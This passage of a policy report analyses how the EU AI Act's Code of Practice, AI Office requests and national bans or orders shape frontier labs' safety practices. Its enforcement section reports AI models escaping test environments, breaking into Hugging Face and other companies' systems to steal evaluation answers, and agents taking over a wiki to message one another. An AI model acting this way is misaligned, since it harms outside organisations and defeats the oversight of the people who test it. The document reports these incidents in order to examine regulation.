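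A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary hold it back or withdraw it. On paper, the Code can therefore require labs to change or delay development, the most costly level of safety practice. But each lab sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code sets no numerical limit. The AI Office can object to lenient criteria, and its power to fine gives its objections some force.

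By default, a lab must have outside evaluators assess its model. They must be independent of the lab and have enough time, computing and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A lab can skip this step if the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can do this work and several labs may want them at the same time. After release, the lab must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and may not retaliate against those who follow its rules.

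The lab names the attackers its security is meant to keep out. The minimum includes dishonest insiders and a criminal group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include encryption, background checks on staff, a register of every copy of the weights, and isolation to stop a model from copying itself out. A foreign intelligence service has far more than €1 million, so a lab could meet this minimum and still have its model stolen by one.

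The Code sets deadlines for a first incident report according to the harm. A lab has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. California generally allows fifteen days, so the Code requires faster reporting in the worst cases.

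Most of this goes into the model report, where the lab justifies its decision to proceed, describes the conditions under which that justification would fail, and provides all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The lab also outlines how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

Suppose a lab learns on 1 March that a model in training will cross the threshold, and it plans a European release on 1 June. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that last day and has no framework yet, it must approve one by 12 April and send it to the AI Office within five business days. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so testers need the model by about the start of May. The model report is due by 1 June. If the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith, the lab can send a shorter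 interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore receive the full evidence only after the release.

### What stays confidential

Most of this material never becomes public. EU confidentiality rules protect what labs send to the AI Office, including trade secrets.

| Material | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
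| Model report | The full text, minus anything national security law requires the lab to remove | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluations before release | Available reports, within confidentiality limits | Whatever the evaluators publish |
| Incident reports | A first report in 2 to 15 days, then updates | Nothing required |
| Detailed architecture | A description on request | Nothing required |
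| Summary of training content | The published summary | The same summary |

The exception for national security law may become more important. If US agencies classify the results of their own cyber tests, a lab may have to remove those results from its report to the AI Office, which would then lack information about one of the dangers it most wants to examine.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This total somewhat overstates the safety chapter's reach, since it includes small European firms whose models are far below the chapter's threshold. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

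Google signed the Code, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe, and he objected to requirements that might expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show the Commission another adequate way to meet its transparency and copyright duties. It said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it objected particularly to the copyright provisions.

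Meta refused to sign any of the Code, PPC Land reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it gave up a ready-made way of showing compliance and some goodwill, because the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission also promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet met all their commitments as acting in good faith.

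xAI's choice is perhaps the more informative of the two. A company that was willing to refuse parts of the Code in public still accepted the safety chapter, which suggests that it expected that chapter to cost it little.

### Releases that came late or not at all

Labs have delayed several products in Europe, but they have rarely cited the safety duties described above as the reason. Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, almost four months after its American and British launch. It had postponed an earlier date after the Irish data protection regulator said the company had supplied too little information about privacy. Meta postponed its AI assistant in June 2024 after the same regulator asked it to stop preparing to train on Europeans' public posts, and launched the assistant in March 2025.

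Meta has also withheld models from the EU entirely. In 2024 it kept its multimodal Llama models out, citing regulatory uncertainty, which was again mainly about whether it could lawfully train on Europeans' data. A few lines in the licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, excluded companies and individuals based in the EU from the rights it granted to others.

OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't make it available in the EU until the end of February 2025. It gave no detailed reason for the delay. The EU's AI Act can't be the whole explanation, because the December release also excluded Britain, where the Act doesn't apply.

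All of these decisions came before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, though they may still reflect worry about the coming rules. A study described in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also points to data protection law rather than the AI Act.

The most striking recent case, reported in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (10 September 2026), is harder to interpret. The US government had placed export controls on Anthropic's models three months earlier, so the delay may have had more to do with US policy than with EU rules. The cause matters to European officials because a delay due to EU rules would indicate how burdensome the lab finds them, whereas one due to export controls would show that Europe's access depends on another government's decision.

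None of these delays made a model safer for the rest of the world. When a lab launches a model in Europe two months after the United States, it has usually changed its paperwork or how it handles data, and the model's dangerous capabilities are the same in both places.

### Safety frameworks before and after the Code

The documents the Code requires are a better place to look for its influence, but labs had begun to write them for other reasons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. California then made such frameworks compulsory from January 2026. The most useful evidence is therefore a change that appears after the Code and that neither the Seoul promise nor Californian law would explain.

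Google DeepMind's framework contains the best candidate for a change prompted by the Code. Version 2, of February 2025, covered misuse risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as models that deceive their developers. Version 3, of 22 September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google had agreed to sign the Code less than two months before, and manipulation is one of the four dangers that the Code requires every signatory to assess. California's law, signed a week after version 3 appeared, doesn't include manipulation in its definition of catastrophic risk. Google reported tests for manipulation when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

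DeepMind's announcement, however, presented the new threshold as building on its research into how AI systems manipulate people, which began before the Code. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind already had the methods and the Code gave it a reason to add them to the framework that year. If so, the Code influenced what Google tests for, but there is no public evidence that Google changed or delayed a model because of a manipulation result.

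OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. Three months later, the Code required signatories to assess a closely related danger. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework and addressed the Code in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. No other lab has linked a framework to the Code so directly. But the new framework explains how existing practices satisfy both the Code and California's law, so it is weak evidence that either one changed those practices.

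Anthropic also separated its legal duties from its own promises. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, predates the Code. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as its response to California's law. When it announced version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said the framework also covered the EU's Code and New York's law. Version 3.0 dropped the company's best-known commitment, which was not to train or release a model beyond a given level of danger without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 had already allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

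Anthropic had signed the Code by then, but the Code didn't prevent the change. The Code still requires Anthropic to proceed only when it judges the risks acceptable, so the two documents are now slightly inconsistent. The AI Office is entitled to see the full text of the framework that Anthropic relies on under the Code, and to ask how the company defines "acceptable" now that it has dropped its earlier promise.

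xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 but missed its own May deadline for the final version. It released Grok 4 on 9 July without a safety report, and researchers at rival labs publicly criticised it for this. At the end of July it said it would sign the Code's safety chapter, and on 20 August it published both the final framework and a report on Grok 4. Given this timing, the Code probably helped, but the promise made in Seoul and the public criticism could have led xAI to publish the same documents. The Act did not yet require them for Grok 4, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

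Meta, the large developer that didn't sign, is a poor comparison because the Act and California's law both bind it anyway.

### Whether the Code only wrote down existing practice

Sceptics can make a good case that the Code mostly codified what labs were already doing. Six of the largest American developers had published frameworks by February 2025, five months before the Code appeared, and most of those documents already had capability thresholds with matching safeguards. Labs were also already publishing reports with major models and hiring outside testers. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers of such models accept as best. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, it said that the framework the Code required would build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A government that requires what a company was already doing has no leverage in the sense used here,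 and nearly every large American lab was ready to sign, as one would expect if the Code required little that was new.

Defenders of the Code can answer that existing practice was uneven and easy to abandon. Grok 4 went six weeks without a safety report. For a new model covered by the Code, the lab would have to give the AI Office at least an interim report at release and the full report about three weeks later. A lab that ignores its duties under the Act also risks a fine of 3% of its turnover, while breaking a promise made at a summit does some damage to its reputation. The Code also asks for things that few labs did routinely, such as forecasts of when their models will reach the next risk tier, raw samples of test results, and a written explanation to a regulator of why the remaining risk is acceptable.

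The sceptics are mostly right about the parts of the Code that outsiders can see. Its clearest effect in the public documents is a risk category that Google added, followed by some faster paperwork at xAI. But the Code's more demanding requirements concern documents that go only to the AI Office. Outsiders would not know if a lab had added a safeguard in the spring of 2026 to avoid having to explain its absence in a model report. The AI Office could settle part of the argument, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many model reports it sent back with questions and how often the lab then changed a safeguard or a release date.

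## Enforcing the European conditions

The AI Office's powers over frontier labs began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal questions within about three weeks. It then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and in November it asked them for more information. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes these requests but mentions no finding, commitment or fine.

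The incidents also exposed a weakness in the AI Act, which legislators wrote mainly for models that companies supply to others. The incidents happened during testing, so the AI Office must establish that it has authority over the labs' conduct as well as find out what they did.

### The incidents

In July, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, left a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of their cyber abilities and entered Hugging Face's live systems. According to The Next Web, they were trying to steal the hidden answers to the evaluation. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses that detail as the starting point for a legal argument discussed below.

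On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three outside organisations (Fortune, 2026). On 18 September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Two earlier OpenAI cases also became public. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. In May, some of its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

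OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). It also filed a report on the wiki, but a Commission spokesman would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters, because the Act requires labs to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly. OpenAI filed no report on RubyGems, and Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged this.

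OpenAI said in September that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to a PYMNTS report citing Reuters. That is a fair description of disclosure to the public, but it is less convincing for disclosure to regulators, because OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI could still argue that taking over an abandoned wiki was not a serious incident under the Code.

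### What the AI Office asked

Until August, the AI Office relied mostly on persuasion. At a meeting on 17 July (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*), it explained to companies that had signed the Code how studying the way people use a model could form part of the monitoring required after release. It also discussed clauses that let a lab consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors are already doing so, and warned that a lab could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a clause of this kind.

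The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he probably saw at least one. In EU competition law, the Commission can't fine a company merely for ignoring a "simple" request. The AI Act makes no such exception. Article 101 allows a fine if a company intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

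In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether labs run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional safety duties.

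The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. These may have included OpenAI and Anthropic, since Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 31 July) had reported that officials were talking to both.

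Soares cites an Agence Europe report that more than 30 companies were approached. She describes a separate approach to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Far fewer than 30 companies build frontier models, so this first round probably consisted largely of routine paperwork checks.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

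By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices as a result. Asking about every case was sensible because OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems case. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

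There is little sign so far that these requests changed how either lab develops its models. OpenAI expanded its safety monitoring in August, before any report that the AI Office had sent it formal questions about the incidents. The talks in July may have had some influence, but the break-in is a more obvious cause. By October, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had also demanded documents from both labs over the incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). If OpenAI or Anthropic now announces better containment, the EU will find it hard to show that its questions were the reason.

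The EU can more plausibly take credit for OpenAI's incident report on the German wiki, because OpenAI had little reason to file it with the AI Office except that European law and the Code require such reports. Filing it was a change at the first level of safety practice, publishing or handing over information, and the change was modest if the report arrived months late.

### Whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company

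Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to these models while the labs were testing them. A lab that wanted to deny it had any duties could argue as follows.

1. The Act regulates products, so a lab's duties depend on its placing a model on the EU market.
2. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market.
3. The lab was testing the models when they broke out, and it had never released the one most involved.
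4. The lab therefore had no duty under the Act to contain that model or to report what it did.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives the first premise some support. He told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have not agreed whether, or how, the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times likewise reported that the Hugging Face break-in fell into a murky area for enforcement.

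The Commission rejects the first premise as stated. It told Soares that a lab's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This is persuasive for a model that the lab later sells. For example, a lab may have to notify the Commission about the computing threshold well before release, and a duty to assess risks would achieve little if it began only when customers got access. But the reasoning is weaker for a model the lab never intends to supply to anyone, because there is no release to bring the earlier stages within the Act.

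The second premise has an exception, because Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that a model inside another company's live systems is in the real world, whatever the lab intended. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition fits a planned trial with real users much better than an escape. A court might accept the broader reading, but the Commission would be unwise to rely on it alone.

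The third premise is the easiest to challenge in the Hugging Face case. Sol was OpenAI's flagship, and an exemption for work done before release gives little protection to tests on a model that is already on sale. OpenAI might answer that it was testing a different version, perhaps with fewer safeguards. One reason for the AI Office to request technical records is that it would need them to judge that claim.

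It is harder to determine whether the rules cover the internal research model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they cover internal use if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš similarly argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house, and notes how heavily labs say they rely on AI for their own research and development.

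If an unreleased model writes much of the code behind a lab's commercial products, the lab will struggle to argue that the model is inessential. But the lab could reply that a model is "essential" only if the service would stop without it, which is rarely true of a research tool. A break-in that exposed Europeans' personal data would probably meet the second condition by affecting their rights, but one that reached only test answers might not. The answer to the Commission's question about whether the EU was affected may therefore help determine whether the Act applies. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could reject both conditions.

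The Commission has a fairly strong case on the Hugging Face break-in and a weak one on an incident that involves only an internal model. Bastians and Herbosch similarly argue that OpenAI had to report the break-in under the Act, but that labs may not have to report future incidents. This gap is serious because labs often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. A lab that considers such a model out of scope will not report its escapes, so the AI Office may never learn of them or have the chance to dispute the lab's view.

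The AI Office can partly avoid the problem by asking about models that are clearly covered. OpenAI and Anthropic supply models in the EU and must assess those models' risks. The office can ask what a company learned about its released models from an internal model's escape, and the November question about changes to risk assessment was roughly that.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the companies are keeping their commitments under the Code. Both companies have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. One advantage is that a lab would have to explain why it was not following a document it had signed, but the Code cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

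Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, now applies to ChatGPT because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. But Uuk cites Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, who points out that this law does not regulate how companies build or train models. It is therefore of little use against a model escaping during testing.

### From a request to a fine

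The rules for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under them, the European Commission can request information, test a model and ask for safeguards without first opening formal proceedings. Headlines about the EU "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic therefore don't mean that either company is formally facing a fine.

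If written answers leave important doubts, the next stage is an evaluation. The Commission adopts a decision stating what access it needs and by when. It can also specify how fast the connection must be and how many queries it must handle, so a lab can't satisfy the decision with access too slow to use.

If the Commission wants outside experts to run the tests, it normally finds them through an open call, which it can also use to build a standing list. Before appointing anyone, it considers shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. The lab can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence.

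To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the lab its preliminary findings. The lab can ask for more time to reply. Its reply is limited to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives after the deadline.

The lab can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. Outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the lab names in advance, can usually read the documents without redactions, but the lab's own employees cannot. If another company objects to disclosing something it considers secret, the Commission has to rule on the objection, which can add weeks.

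The whole process is likely to take more than a year. Under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law on large technology companies, the Commission opened proceedings against Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined them in April 2025. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in a fine in about February 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of withdrawing its predecessor, so by the time the Commission imposed a fine, the lab would have replaced the models involved several times.

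The Commission is unlikely to run out of time to impose a fine, though. It has five years from the conduct, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Time spent in court does not count. For the Hugging Face break-in, the ten-year maximum would end in July 2036, or later if the case goes to court. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for failing to report the RubyGems incident in May, because the duty to report was already in force but the power to fine was not.

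### The people available to check the answers

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If each of the 30 or so companies approached since August sent a substantial reply, the unit would have little more than one person per company. The real ratio is better, because many of those companies have no systemic-risk models and other units handle copyright. But the unit's staff would also have to read model reports, follow up on incidents and test models.

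Politicians have begun to complain about enforcement. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

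The Scientific Panel provides some of that expertise. The Commission appointed its 60 independent members in June for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission, they include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, and Herbosch, who has described the gap in incident reporting.

The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk if a simple majority of its members agree. An alert allows the office to demand documents, evaluate the model or request safeguards, and can lead the Commission to place the model in the systemic-risk category. The panel can also seek information through one of its members if at least a third of them (20 people) authorise it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* sets out both procedures.

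The panel's first practical contribution was to propose questions for the AI Office to include in its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, following a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. This probably made the requests harder to answer vaguely. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, without an open call, which could save a good deal of time. But most members are academics with other jobs. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what its first work on evaluations and particular risks should cover.

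Independent evaluators outside the panel are also scarce. The Code requires labs to hire outside testers, so the people best qualified to check a lab's claims for the Commission may recently have worked for that lab or a competitor. The rules do not automatically exclude them, but the Commission has to weigh those contracts, and a lab can easily cite them to object to an expert it dislikes.

### Where enforcement can break down

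A lab can be slow to answer a regulator's request. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. The Commission could not compel access then, but it can now set a deadline and fine a lab that misses it. If access to the next model of comparable importance also takes months, the new powers will have made little practical difference.

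Incident reports are harder to speed up, because the AI Office usually can't set a deadline for reporting an incident it doesn't know about. Its whistleblower tool may help, since employees will often know about an escape before any regulator does.

A lab can also answer on time and say very little. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, and a second set may be longer without being more useful. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". The Commission could therefore fine a lab for a misleading answer without first proving that the lab had managed its risks poorly. But it would still have to know that something was missing, which may be difficult because the lab chooses which logs to keep and which tests to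 describe.

Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders about this problem from The Future Society, two other civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what labs declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop ways to verify those declarations, for example on computing use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The first proposal seems more urgent, since the Commission can't defend a severe penalty in court if it has only the lab's own account.

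A court case could delay enforcement much longer than a poor answer. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in its final judgment in September 2024. A lab fined over an internal model would have better grounds for appeal than Google did, because no court has yet ruled on whether the Act covers such models. If the lab won, the Commission would lose authority over internal deployment at every other lab too. The risk of political retaliation also makes officials cautious. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026.

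The Commission may therefore do better to negotiate binding commitments than to seek a fine. Pandit suggests that regulators could require a lab to restrict a model's internet access until it has fixed the safety problems. OpenAI or Anthropic could agree to that within weeks without conceding that the Act covers its internal models. The Commission could then fine the company if it broke the commitment. Such an agreement would change how a lab tests its models, whereas answering a questionnaire would not. But the AI Office would need access to the lab's internal records to verify compliance.

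## Using bans, orders and ministerial pressure in single countries

A single country can act quickly by blocking an AI service, ordering a change under existing law, or calling in a company's executives and threatening to regulate. In 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, used an existing privacy law to get ChatGPT withdrawn from the country within two days, whereas a fine under the EU's AI Act is likely to take more than a year. AI companies have usually made concessions in response to such pressure, but these have mostly been changes to how a product treats local users.

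### How the three tools work

A communications ministry or regulator usually decides whether to block a service, and in Indonesia and Malaysia it can do so without going to court first. It tells internet providers to stop connecting users to the service, and the block can take effect the same day. Many providers block the service only in their DNS, the directory that turns web addresses into server numbers. Users can get round that by choosing another directory or using a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from abroad. A regulator can also ask Apple and Google to drop an app from their local stores, but installed copies keep working. The block ends when the ministry accepts the company's assurances. The ministry has a reason to accept them fairly soon, because its own citizens have lost the service.

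Orders under existing law come from a privacy, consumer or online-safety regulator, which is often independent of ministers. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a regulator restrict a company's use of personal data at once and investigate afterwards. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, normally investigates first and can then fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to block the service. The company usually carries out an order itself by changing the product or refusing connections from the country. Users can often get around either measure with a VPN. An order ends when the company meets the regulator's conditions or a court annuls it.

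A minister can summon executives within days without a special law, but executives who live abroad can usually refuse to come. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to attend an Australian Senate hearing planned for 1 October 2026, citing short notice. Both appeared before another parliamentary committee five days later, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. A summons places no restrictions on users, so they have nothing to get around. But the company can satisfy it with promises that nobody can check, and the pressure fades with public attention unless the minister turns it into law.

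### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data, told people too little about this use and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. It responded by making ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

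In April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had expanded its privacy notice, created a form for people in Europe to object to the use of their data in training, and started asking users in Italy to confirm their age. That same week OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI did not credit Italy for the setting, but the Garante's conditions are plausibly part of the reason it was added.

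The privacy controls lasted, but a court overturned the penalty. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, a penalty the company called disproportionate, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the start of the case to the original order, almost three years before the annulment.

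The court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in March 2023, so each national regulator was free to act. By the time of the fine it had one in Ireland, and the GDPR normally gives the lead to the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment. Other regulators can still take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months. Italy could therefore probably impose another short emergency order on OpenAI, but it would struggle to follow it with a fine.

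### DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose chatbot had just become very popular, what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 29 January the app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores, and the next day the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The threat was again a GDPR fine, but DeepSeek had no known office or assets in Italy from which to collect it. Many users could still reach the website, and DeepSeek announced no change to the product in response to the order.

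South Korea's privacy regulator raised similar concerns and got further. DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean law and suspended new downloads on 15 February. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and that the text of users' prompts had gone to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. For its Korean service, DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts in April and rewrote its privacy policy, and it resumed downloads on 28 April.

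Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems or devices within about a week of the Italian order. Their bans protected official data but set no conditions for the company to meet. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, later succeeded where the Garante had not. It opened a case in June 2025 over DeepSeek's weak warnings that its answers might be false, and closed it around the turn of the year after DeepSeek made binding commitments to clearer warnings. DeepSeek had denied being subject to European privacy law, but it was willing to negotiate with an Italian authority once the request was easy to meet.

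None of these demands concerned dangerous capabilities. Demands that did would have been hard to enforce, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Anyone in Italy can run a copy, or use one that another company hosts, even if DeepSeek's own app is blocked.

### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in underwear or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Governments on several continents demanded that xAI stop Grok from producing such images.

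Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia restricted it a day later, and the Philippines followed within the week. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, which could lead to fines and a court-ordered block. Parliament had already passed a law making it an offence to create such images, and the British government said it would bring that law into force.

xAI changed course in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which Downing Street called insulting to victims. On 14 January it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for every user. It also said it would prevent users from generating such images of real people in countries where they are illegal. The restriction on editing therefore applied worldwide, and the one on generating new images varied by country.

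The blocks were easy to evade, since a VPN or a different DNS setting was enough, and Malaysians could still reach Grok through X. They were also brief. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later in January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February on condition that xAI kept its promises. The new safeguards worked only partly, and all three countries lifted their blocks before anyone had shown that the safeguards were reliable. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement could still get sexualised images from it, sometimes after telling it that the person had not consented.

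### Canada and OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate if the company did not make changes, according to Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026).

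In a letter two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised that the company would keep strengthening its rules for referring users to the police, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local helplines and get better at detecting banned users who return. OpenAI made the last promise because the killer had opened a second account, which the company found only after the police released the killer's name.

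The most important change may have come earlier. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. She added that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. Global News asked when OpenAI made the changes but got no answer. If it made them before the shooting, Canadian pressure didn't cause them. The letter does, however, attribute the police contacts to the ministers' request.

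In early March, Solomon met OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to CKOM, Altman agreed to provide a report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders, and Solomon was to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model. Solomon also said OpenAI would review old cases under its new criteria, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

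The contacts with police apply only in Canada. The referral criteria seem to apply more widely, though O'Leary offered to adapt them to "the Canadian context". The letter contains no deadlines or figures to check the promises against, so it is hard to tell whether they lasted. Geist also doubts that more reporting is the right goal and would prefer more transparency about what companies do with such cases. His doubt is reasonable, because with a lower threshold companies also report more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

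### Which governments can take credit

The table applies the five tests for whether a demand caused a change.

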